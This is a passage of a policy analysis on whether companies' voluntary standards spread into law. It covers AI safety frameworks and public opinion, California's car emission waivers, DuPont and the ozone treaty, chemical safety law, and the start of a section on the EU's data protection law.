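No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. This suggests that reassuring information can change opinion on AI rules, but the messages described the technology's effects, not companies' promises.

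Polls show that voluntary commitments have not satisfied the American public. In June 2026, nearly three years after the first safety framework, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. The poll cannot rule out that support for a requirement would have been even higher without the companies' frameworks. The preference is weaker in some other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of rules. On average, respondents favoured government authority over private authority, but those in Brazil leaned slightly towards self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

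Distrust of AI companies may keep the public asking for a law. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, another poll from June 2026, found that 43 percent of Americans thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly to protect the public. People this suspicious are unlikely to stop wanting a law just because a company publishes a policy. But they may also doubt a leading company that sincerely asks for a binding rule.

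Researchers could separate these effects by telling one group about a company's safety framework, telling a second group about both the framework and the company's endorsement of a specific bill, and telling a third group nothing. They would then ask all three groups about that bill and a stricter one. The answers would show whether the framework raises support for a law as strict as the framework, lowers support for stricter laws, or does both.

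## Standards built into a product sold in a large market: car emissions

Strict rules on car exhaust have spread from one government to another for more than sixty years, often with help from companies that could already meet them. In 1959 California told its public health department to set limits on exhaust, and during the 1960s the state developed the country's first vehicle emission standards. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars so that carmakers would not face a different rule in each state. California's members of Congress negotiated an exception, citing the state's air pollution and its head start in controlling it.

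The exception remains in section 209 of the Clean Air Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), it covers any state that had adopted emission standards for new cars before 30 March 1966, and only California had. California asks the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive preemption for each new rule. The EPA must agree unless it finds that California was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the Act's general requirements, which include giving carmakers enough time to comply. California has made more than 100 requests since 1967, and the EPA has refused only one, in 2008.

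Other states cannot write their own car standards, but section 177 of the Act lets them adopt California's if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. A carmaker therefore never has to build for more than two sets of limits. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of the new cars and light trucks registered in the United States in 2023.

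### Why carmakers may prefer one design

Suppose a company sells a million cars a year in the United States, a tenth of them in California, the only state with a strict emissions rule. A car that meets the rule costs $200 more to build. Keeping a second, dirtier version for the other states costs $130 million a year in extra engineering, testing and shorter production runs. Selling the clean version everywhere would add $180 million to the cost of the 900,000 cars sold outside California, so the company makes both. If enough states copy California that the rule covers 40 percent of sales, the added cost falls to $120 million, and making only the clean version is cheaper.

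The company then sells the clean car in states that never required it, which is de facto spread. It pays $120 million a year for equipment that a competitor selling mainly in those states can leave out. A stricter law there would raise the competitor's costs but not the company's, so the company has a reason to lobby for one, which would be de jure spread.

David Vogel based the California effect on this reasoning in his book *Trading Up* (1995). The effect depends on four conditions. The strict market has to be large and rich enough to justify redesigning a product. The rule has to be a product standard, because trade law lets a government turn away cars that fail its exhaust limits. Companies from places with weaker rules have to sell a lot in the strict market. And some of those companies have to gain at home from a stricter law. If a condition fails, trade may leave standards unchanged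 or even lower them. Vogel accepted this possibility, but he thought the upward effect had usually been stronger for product standards.

Cars easily meet the second condition but are less uniform than the example suggests. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, explain that manufacturers share engines across many countries but often fit different catalytic converters in each, because the more effective ones cost much more. Cars are thus partly divisible, meaning that a firm can offer different versions in different jurisdictions. Advanced engines and converters also need cleaner petrol, which refiners generally supply only when governments require it. De facto spread of the technology was therefore only partial.

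### How American limits reached Europe

In 1970 Congress set out to cut carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from new cars by 90 percent. The technology was not ready, and according to Saikawa the limits did not take effect until 1983. Even so, foreign companies that sold cars in America had to prepare for them. Japan tightened its rules soon after the American decision and had them in force by 1978. Germany and Britain, Europe's two large car exporters, proposed the American limits to the United Nations commission that set European standards at the time. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal, and Europe adopted more moderate limits.

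The three-way catalytic converter, which turns all three pollutants into less harmful gases, eventually met the American limits. It requires unleaded petrol and precise control of the fuel-air mixture. The equipment raises the price of a small car proportionally more than the price of a large one.

By the early 1980s German carmakers were fitting catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, while most of the cars they sold at home had none. Acid rain and dying forests then became a major political issue in West Germany, and in 1983 the government announced that it would require American-level limits. It could not easily do so alone, because each member of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had to admit cars that met the Community's own limits. The government therefore pressed the Community to tighten them. Case studies cited by Perkins and Neumayer found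 that the carmakers' American business considerably strengthened the government's support for stricter limits. Such limits gave German firms an advantage over some European rivals, at least in the short term.

French and Italian makers of small cars resisted. So did Britain, which had changed sides since the 1970s. Its industry was counting on "lean-burn" engines, which mix more air with the fuel and were meant to make three-way converters unnecessary. In 1985 the member governments compromised by dividing cars by engine size. Cars above two litres, a class in which German firms were strong, would need converters. Smaller cars got looser limits that cheaper technology could meet. Denmark wanted stricter limits for all cars and held up the deal until the Single European Act of 1987 allowed the other governments to outvote it.

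The same Act gave the European Parliament more influence, which led to stricter limits for small cars. In 1988 ministers agreed on a limit that small cars could meet without a three-way converter. In April 1989 the Parliament demanded limits as strict as the American ones, and the European Commission supported it. Under the new procedure, ministers could then change the text only unanimously. They accepted the stricter limits that summer, to apply from 1992. A 1991 directive extended them to larger cars, and the combined standard became Euro 1.

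The European case comes close to a firm-led upward pull, because companies that could already meet a strict standard backed a law that would burden their rivals. But the German carmakers had not adopted a private standard. American law had forced the technology on them, and they had mostly sold cars without it at home. Their interest was also not enough by itself, since Germany was already exporting cars to America in the 1970s, when its first proposal failed. The carmakers were bootleggers in Yandle's terms, and they succeeded only after Baptists had joined them and the voting rules had changed. By 1989, public alarm about forests was widespread, and no single government could veto the result.

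### Do exports to strict markets raise standards at home?

Perkins and Neumayer tested whether the pattern holds more widely in up to 147 countries, excluding rich countries and European Union members. They graded each country's 2008 emission limits for new petrol cars from 0 (weaker than Euro 1, or no limits) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4). They measured how many cars and car parts each country exported from 2003 to 2007, giving more weight to exports to countries with stricter standards. In their main comparison, they held average income and the number of cars on the road constant.

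Countries that exported more to strict markets had stricter standards. A one-standard-deviation increase in the export measure raised the odds of having a standard one level stricter by 90 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 66 percent. The same increase in foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 45 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 59 percent.

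The export result also held in a harder test, which followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008 and so controlled for lasting differences between them, but the investment result did not. Perkins and Neumayer give this failure little weight because they had to fill many gaps in the investment figures with zeros. Still, it leaves the evidence for an effect of foreign investment weaker than the evidence for an effect of exports.

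Saikawa studied when countries first adopted comprehensive limits on car emissions, defined as limits at least as strict as the first Japanese, American or European standards that required catalytic converters. Only the United States and Japan had adopted such limits by 1976, but 67 countries had by 2009, 36 of them developing countries. Across 129 countries from 1980 to 2000, a country was more likely to adopt limits when a larger share of its car exports went to countries that already had them. The estimate implies that the odds of adoption in a given year were about six times as high for a country that sent all its car exports to such markets as for one that sent none, which would raise a 1 percent chance to nearly 6 percent. The estimate for developing countries was similar but less certain, and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

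Competition between exporters also mattered. Countries with few export markets, or only a small share of them, were more likely to adopt limits. Saikawa argues that their carmakers used clean technology to stand out from rivals and then wanted the same rule at home. Countries with worse pollution, estimated from transport's carbon dioxide emissions, were no more likely to adopt limits. Car exports were roughly twice as high when both the exporting and importing countries had standards as when only the exporter did, except for lower-middle-income exporters.

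Fredriksson and Millimet were more sceptical in *Is There a "California Effect" in US Environmental Policymaking?* (2002). They examined American states' overall spending on pollution abatement and found that California played at best a minor role.

The results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Overall abatement spending includes the cost of cleaning up factories, which falls under process standards. A steel mill in Ohio gains no better access to Californian customers by cleaning its chimneys, so under Vogel's argument Ohio has no reason to follow California on chimneys. When Perkins and Neumayer added a country's general openness to trade and investment to their analysis, it made no detectable difference to car standards, while car exports to strict markets still did. They also describe earlier studies of 24 mostly European countries that used total trade and found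 little clear effect. The California effect seems real for a product sold in a strict market, but weak or absent for environmental policy in general.

Neither study of car exports includes direct evidence of companies lobbying. Perkins and Neumayer accept that a government might simply copy its main trading partners, or tighten standards to help its exporters compete, without any pressure from firms. Saikawa's interviews in China provide some of this evidence. Companies with the technology lobbied for European standards, and the government adopted them in 2000 over strong opposition from other domestic firms. But those companies, like the German ones, were promoting at home a standard that foreign governments had written. The statistics show that strict laws spread through trade, but not whether a company's own stricter practice can start the process.

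### The 2019 agreement with California

A closer test came when the first Trump administration proposed freezing federal greenhouse-gas limits for cars at their 2020 level. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a voluntary agreement with California to cut the greenhouse-gas emissions of the new cars they sold nationwide by 3.7 percent a year through model year 2026. This was less than the roughly 5 percent a year that existing federal rules required, but far more than the proposed freeze. The agreement gave the companies one national target to plan for and California some protection in case it lost its waiver.

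In response, the Justice Department investigated whether the four competitors had broken antitrust law by agreeing among themselves on what to sell. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. Maxwell and colleagues favoured this kind of coordination, but the inquiry suggests that a hostile government can make it risky without bringing a case. The administration also responded by withdrawing California's waiver for greenhouse-gas limits in September 2019. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the government in the litigation that followed.

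The agreement outlasted the administration. Under President Biden, the EPA tightened the federal limits in December 2021, citing the companies' agreements with California as evidence that carmakers could meet stricter rules. It restored California's waiver in 2022, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) recounts. The voluntary standard therefore contributed to a law, but the change of president probably explains most of the tightening, since an administration committed to climate policy would have wanted stricter limits anyway.

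Truck makers later made a similar deal with California, the Clean Truck Partnership, and it broke down. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline, four manufacturers sued in August 2025 to escape the zero-emission sales targets they had agreed to, and the Justice Department moved to join them three days later. California sued the companies for breaking the agreement, but at the end of October a federal court temporarily barred the state from trying to enforce it. Helping companies leave a voluntary standard, as the national government did in 2025, is much easier than opposing companies that want to keep one, as it did in 2019.

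### The federal reversals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration did more than withdraw a single waiver. The table lists its main steps and the latest reported status of the lawsuits as of December 2026.

| Federal step | What it affects | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: Congress repeals three waivers | California's electric-car requirement and two sets of truck rules | California and 10 other states sued; still pending in September 2026 |
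| February 2026: EPA repeals its greenhouse-gas rules for vehicles | All federal greenhouse-gas limits on cars and trucks | States including Massachusetts and California sued; still pending in mid-November 2026 |
| March 2026: Justice Department sues California's air regulator | The state's own carbon dioxide limits and electric-vehicle targets for cars | Filed in federal court in California |
| June 2026: EPA sends Congress four more waivers | Older California rules, including its 2009 greenhouse-gas limits | A judge blocked the step on 2 September; the government appealed on 15 September |

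The most important rule lost in 2025 was Advanced Clean Cars II, which would have required all new cars sold in California to be zero-emission by 2035. Congress repealed its waiver under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel a recent regulation by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The Senate used the Act even though the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver is not a regulation.

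California's challenge to this repeal faces an obstacle, because courts are reluctant to review how Congress runs its own procedures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *California v. United States* filings that courts have no power to do so here. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge saw "some irregularity" in the process but suggested that the states' argument was legally untested (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*).

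The states did better against the EPA's second attempt, on which Congress had not yet voted. Judge Beryl Howell called the relabelling of waivers as rules "gamesmanship" and ordered the agency to undo it as far as it could (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Her ruling is preliminary. If the government wins its appeal and Congress repeals these waivers too, the Harvard programme expects greenhouse-gas regulation of vehicles to effectively end in California and the states that follow it.

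The EPA had already repealed the federal greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles in February 2026, when it rescinded their legal basis, its 2009 finding that these emissions endanger public health. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the challenge to this decision was still pending on 19 November.

### How durable is the pull?

The reversals show that within one country, a large state's influence on standards lasts only as long as the national government permits it. Seventeen states had copied at least some of California's rules. This made the strict market much larger but did not make the rules harder to remove, because Section 177 lets those states enforce only standards for which California has a waiver. When Congress cancels a waiver, all of them lose the power to enforce the rule at once.

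Company support did not protect the rules either. Shepardson reported that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief before Congress acted in 2025. The example of the two car designs suggests why companies might accept catalytic converters but resist an electric-car requirement. If the clean version costs $1,000 more per car instead of $200, a company saves money by keeping a cheaper version for the other states, even when the strict states account for 80 percent of sales. Adding $1,000 to the remaining 200,000 cars would cost $200 million, while running two designs would cost $130 million. The savings from a single design give companies a reason to accept a stricter law only while the extra cost per car is modest.

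Standards that other countries have written into their own law are much safer from repeal. Euro-based limits in China or South Africa, for example, do not depend on a waiver from Washington. Saikawa found in 2013 that no country had ever rescinded its comprehensive limits on carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. The United States has not rescinded its limits either, although in May 2026 the EPA proposed a two-year delay to the next, stricter round for cars and medium-sized vehicles.

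California has meanwhile partly retreated. Its air regulator repealed much of a rule on truck fleets in September 2025. In March 2026 it made permanent an emergency measure that lets manufacturers meet older state standards while the lawsuits continue. Governor Newsom ordered the regulator to favour complying manufacturers in state purchasing and funding, as the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *Regulatory Whiplash for Heavy-Duty Vehicle and Engine Manufacturers* describes. This rewards companies that voluntarily keep to the stricter standard, but it cannot force their competitors to do the same.

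## A leader with a substitute to sell: ozone-depleting chemicals and chemical safety law

A company that makes a harmful product usually opposes a ban on it, but less so if the company can sell the replacement. A ready substitute is a working replacement that the company could produce in quantity soon after a restriction took effect. If the substitute costs more than the old product, few customers will buy it until a law takes the old product off the market, so the company has a reason to want that law.

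The American chemical company DuPont came close to this position with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold under the name Freon. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean electronics. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

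### From resistance to a pledge

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

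Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, acted first, announcing in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols. The private standard came before the federal ban and showed that companies could comply with a ban. But it may not have made much difference to the law, because Oregon had already passed its own ban, a federal task force had recommended restrictions if further research confirmed the danger, and consumers were turning against the sprays anyway.

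European governments rejected the American approach, so producers such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. The loss left them with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the controls to other uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure for regulation soon eased, because the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), but it now stopped funding the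 research. By then it had identified HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and car air conditioners. Dialogue Earth dates the identification to 1976 and DuPont's patent on a manufacturing process to 1980.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. In September 1986 the Alliance, and then DuPont, endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century.

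In March 1988 a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 percent in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This private standard was stricter than the law, since the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. The treaty's members then matched it, agreeing in London in June 1990 to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

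Falkner argues that DuPont's pledge changed the negotiations because governments doubted that industry could do without CFCs, and the world's largest producer now implied that it could. Governments had no research programmes into substitutes, so they depended on companies to tell them what was feasible. The German chemical company Hoechst, which earned about 0.5 percent of its revenue from CFCs, made a similar pledge in April 1989. It said it would stop making them by 1995 and urged its government to seek matching cuts across Europe. At the London meeting, the European Community wanted to end production by 1997, but the parties agreed on 2000, the date the United States preferred. DuPont doubted that it could be ready sooner.

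DuPont eventually moved faster than some of its customers could. It planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American carmakers warned that the air conditioners in 140 million cars would need them for servicing. The government then asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

### Why a ban in one country was not enough

The substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs. This hardly mattered to most buyers of finished goods. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at seven times the price adds $6. But a refrigerator manufacturer had no reason to pay even that while its competitors could still buy CFCs.

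Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, half of them abroad, at a price of 1 per tonne and a profit margin of 5 percent, so it earns 5. A substitute would sell for 7 per tonne with a margin of 10 percent, before fixed costs of 15 a year for research and new factories. If every country bans CFCs and the company's sales fall to 40 tonnes of the substitute, it earns 28 before the fixed costs and 13 after them. If only its own country bans CFCs, it could sell 20 tonnes of the substitute at home and earn 14, which does not cover the fixed costs. It would therefore drop the substitute and earn only 2.5 from selling CFCs abroad.

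The company would prefer a worldwide ban to no ban, and no ban to a ban only at home. A credible threat of domestic rules can therefore lead it to stop opposing regulation and support a treaty. A worldwide ban also raises rivals' costs, and smaller competitors may be unable to afford the research and factories that substitutes require. Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers, especially those in developing countries, as the treaty's main losers.

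### Why did DuPont change sides?

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise commercial advantage. CFCs had become a low-margin bulk product, while the substitutes were specialty chemicals that few companies could make. DuPont had experience developing such chemicals and had already made some progress on the substitutes. In 1988, the head of its Freon division spoke of a "billion-pound market" for them. Some observers have suggested that expiring patents also gave DuPont a motive, but its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

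Commercial advantage does not explain the timing very well. DuPont knew about HFC-134a in 1980, when CFC profits were already poor, yet it fought the EPA's proposal and then stopped its research. European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, but DuPont had no factory to make HFC-134a at the time and did not plan to begin commercial production until the end of 1990.

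Fear of American rules fits the timing better. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that companies in the United States came to prefer a treaty because they expected Congress or the EPA to restrict only American companies if the treaty failed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that a DuPont manager and the Alliance's director both considered strict domestic rules inevitable unless the industry acted. The industry already knew from the aerosol ban how costly such rules could be.

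DuPont's support therefore did not make every rule stricter. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end CFC production within about ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont favoured the 1987 treaty partly because it expected American rules to be stricter. The treaty raised the standard in most of the world, but it may have briefly helped to prevent a stricter one in the United States.

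DuPont said it had followed the science, and the best evidence for this is its 1988 pledge, which came soon after the NASA-led panel's findings. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also gives science a large role. He argues that authoritative assessments, in which many scientists agreed on a joint statement, changed what governments and companies did in a way that individual findings had not. Falkner replies that the 1988 findings did not require a particular policy. Other producers read the same report, and DuPont could have defended the 50 percent cut as a reasonable precaution. It hoped that moving first would give it more say over how the phase-out would work.

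The explanations are compatible if each accounts for a different part of the decision. New science and the threat of domestic rules explain why DuPont acted in 1986 and again in 1988. Its commercial position explains why it could afford to act, and why it asked for a treaty instead of fighting the EPA again. CFCs brought in only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987, so a failed investment in substitutes would not have threatened the company.

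DuPont's gamble only partly succeeded. The law it helped bring about did not let it control what its customers bought. Electronics companies had long insisted that they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, but in 1988 AT&T helped develop a cleaner derived from natural materials, and other manufacturers found ways to skip the cleaning step. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992, costing DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the extra profits producers made as CFCs became scarce, and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs and which DuPont had planned to sell as a transitional substitute.

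The chemical companies also faced cheaper competition promoted by environmental campaigners. In 1992 Greenpeace arranged for a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons such as propane. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 percent of the German household market, which seriously hurt Hoechst's plans for HFC-134a. In the United States, safety rules kept such refrigerators out, and the chemical companies held on to most of the larger market for commercial cooling. A law that restricts the old product without prescribing the new one leaves room for substitutes that the leader doesn't sell.

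### How the treaty spread to other countries

A treaty among the main producers would have had little value if factories had moved to countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by restricting trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to ban CFC imports from these countries from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed outside would therefore lose access to its largest suppliers and customers as more countries joined.

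The negotiators also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. Members later decided this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. The treaty's trade restrictions therefore worked for a product standard but were not extended to a process standard.

Poorer countries had a different objection. Industrial countries had consumed more than 80 percent of all CFCs, and the poorer ones saw no reason to buy more expensive chemicals to solve a problem they had not caused. The original treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, which China and India considered inadequate. At the London meeting in 1990, the industrial countries agreed to a fund that would pay the extra costs of switching. It started with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and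 India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every UN member state belonged to the treaty.

DuPont also gained from the fund, which paid for equipment that used the substitutes. Developing countries had wanted to require companies to license their technology, but the London meeting rejected this. The richer governments therefore paid part of the cost of turning the leader's standard into a global rule, and the chemical companies kept control of their technology. The car exporters in the previous section had no comparable fund, so market access alone had to be valuable enough to persuade their governments.

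### When the substitute became the problem

HFC-134a contains no chlorine and does not destroy ozone, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, as are many other hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). In October 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase HFCs down. By then Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, were selling newer refrigerants with a much smaller warming effect. The main American manufacturers' associations supported the Kigali Amendment, and the Senate approved it in 2022.

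They also supported the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It cuts the production and import of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, attributes the bill's unusual bipartisan support to the fact that companies that make alternative refrigerants have plants in many parts of the country. According to the distributors' association HARDI, the industry had begun preparing for the change before the law passed.

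Besides limiting total supply, the Act lets the EPA restrict HFCs in particular kinds of equipment. The agency did so in 2023 for more than 40 categories. In May 2026, its *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) loosened several of these restrictions, including those for supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and semiconductor plants. The 2023 rule would have limited the refrigerants in new supermarket systems to 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, depending on the system. The 2026 rule raises the limit to 1,400 times until 2032. The EPA estimates that its changes will save equipment owners $976 million by 2050. *EPA Rollbacks Could Raise AC, Refrigeration Costs, Not Promised Savings* (McKenna, 2026) reports that the agency also projects extra emissions equivalent to 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over that period.

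Many manufacturers objected. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, told the EPA that it had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original dates. John Hurst, who directs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, complained to Chemnick that the delay rewards companies that did not invest, including Chinese makers of older equipment. HPAC's *AHRI* (2026) also reports the Alliance's argument that the delay will raise refrigerant prices, because demand for HFCs will stay high while the law continues to cut supply. The EPA accepts that this may happen. The Alliance, which DuPont helped to found under another name in 1980, at first resisted limits on CFCs but was now asking the government to keep limits on their replacements.

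In June 2026 the Alliance and four other industry groups sued to challenge parts of the rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council filed its own challenge in July, noting that the industry had largely supported the earlier deadlines (NRDC, 2026). Eighteen states also sued, while four trade associations whose members depend on refrigeration asked to join the case on the EPA's side (Climate Litigation Database, *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*, 2026). The AIM Act's limits on total supply remain in force. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the EPA carries them out (Kurt, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*, 2026).

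Companies that have invested in a substitute therefore have a reason to defend a law as well as to seek one, but their customers may have reason to oppose it. A family buying a refrigerator barely notices the price of the gas inside it, whereas a supermarket chain pays for a whole new cooling system. According to the EPA, supermarkets earn margins of only 1 to 2 percent, so they can absorb little of such a cost and pass the rest on to shoppers. The manufacturers were also divided. Chemours told Chemnick that the delay would not change underlying demand, and HARDI welcomed another part of the rule, which lets installers use up old stocks of home air conditioners.

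### Chemicals without a ready substitute

DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it knew which chemicals were harmful and which might replace them. For most of the tens of thousands of chemicals on the market, regulators long lacked the data to tell whether they needed replacing. A company that tested its own product thoroughly might only find a reason for the government to restrict it.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did little to change this. DuPont had helped Congress and the EPA draft versions of the law, and its chairman, Irving Shapiro, thought the final version was much better than it would have been if the industry had simply fought it. The Act let some 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without a safety review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal court overturned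 most of the EPA's asbestos ban because the agency had not met this test. In the Act's first 40 years, the EPA restricted only a handful of existing chemicals under this power, including the CFCs in aerosols.

The European Union reversed the burden of proof in 2006 with the REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. It may not sell the substance without a registration. Larger quantities require more data, and from ten tonnes the company must also assess whether people can use the substance safely. For the most dangerous chemicals, the EU can require companies to seek permission for each use. To get it, they must show either that they can adequately control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh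 the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Under the last condition, a company with a ready substitute can use its product as evidence against a competitor's application. But REACH itself came from European legislators, not from a leading firm's private standard. European chemical companies lobbied hard to weaken it, as did the American government and industry. It then spread beyond Europe because the European market is so large, which makes it an example of the Brussels effect.

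Some of that spread was de facto, since foreign suppliers had to produce safety data to keep selling in Europe. De jure spread followed, as South Korea passed a registration law known as K-REACH in 2013 and Turkey adopted a close copy of the European system in 2017. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. China introduced a similar system in 2010, but only for new chemicals, whereas REACH had mainly targeted existing ones. A company that has paid for tests in Europe can often reuse the data in these countries, which gives it less reason to oppose their laws.

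### A federal rule in exchange for limits on the states

The United States did not copy REACH, but its chemical industry came to accept a stricter federal law. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the trade association that under an earlier name had launched Responsible Care, called for reform of the 1976 Act. By then California, Maine, Washington and other states had passed their own chemical laws, and large retailers had begun to ask suppliers to remove particular substances. The weak federal law had shifted demand for regulation to states and retailers, where companies found it harder to manage.

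Suppose different state rules cost a company 30 a year in reformulation, labelling and separate stocks, and a strict federal law would cost it 20. The company saves 10 if the federal law replaces the state rules, but pays up to 50 if both apply. The company will therefore support the federal law only if that law preempts the state rules. Unlike DuPont, it needs neither a substitute to sell nor an advantage over its rivals to benefit, so a whole industry can support such a law.

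Congress made this exchange in June 2016 with the Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act, which passed the House by 403 votes to 12. The EPA must now evaluate the risks of existing chemicals in order of priority, without regard to cost. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy, and it must make a safety finding on each new chemical before companies can sell it. In return, once the EPA restricts a chemical or finds it safe, states generally cannot restrict the same uses because of the same risks. States also generally cannot add new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating it, a provision critics call "pause preemption".

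The states kept part of their power. The Act preserves restrictions they imposed before 22 April 2016 and actions taken under state laws in force in August 2003, which protects California's long-standing requirement to warn consumers about toxic chemicals. States may also require companies to report information and can ask the EPA for a waiver. Industry got less from the AIM Act, which displaced state HFC rules only for a few special uses, such as asthma inhalers, and only for a limited time.

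Whether the public gains from such an exchange depends on how strict the federal rule is and how many people already had a stricter one. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, states with a fifth of the population have rules at 8 and the others have rules at 1, so the average person lives under a rule at 2.4. A uniform federal rule at 5 roughly doubles that average, but it lowers protection in the strict states and stops them from trying even stricter rules that others might copy. The Lautenberg Act reduced this loss by preserving older state rules.

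The two sides of the exchange also take effect at different times. The pause on new state restrictions begins when the EPA defines the scope of an evaluation, but the public isn't protected until the agency finishes the evaluation and writes a rule. The EPA completed the first such rule under the new process in March 2024, nearly eight years after Congress passed the law. The rule banned the one type of asbestos still imported into the country.

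## One version for every market: data protection

The Brussels effect depends on companies preferring to follow one rule everywhere. Its best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations collect and use information about people. When the law took effect on 25 May 2018, some companies changed how they handled the data of people far outside Europe. Others varied their data practices from country to country, which is easier than it is for a carmaker to vary its engines.

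### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford set out her theory in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists the theory's five conditions.

1. Market size. Companies must want to enter the market even on the regulator's terms. A global social network won't give up some 450 million Europeans to avoid a privacy law, but a regional newspaper might. In May 2018 the Chicago Tribune blocked European readers from its website.

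2. Regulatory capacity. The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. A company that earns billions can treat a fine of a few thousand euros as a running cost.

3. Strict rules. A product that meets the European rule should also be legal elsewhere. If only Europe bans a chemical in toys, a manufacturer that leaves it out can sell the same toy in every country.

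4. Inelastic targets. Whatever the law regulates must not be able to move away. A bank can book a trade in another country to escape a tax, but a company cannot move Europe's consumers. Almada puts this condition in terms of demand, which should not change much when the rule applies.

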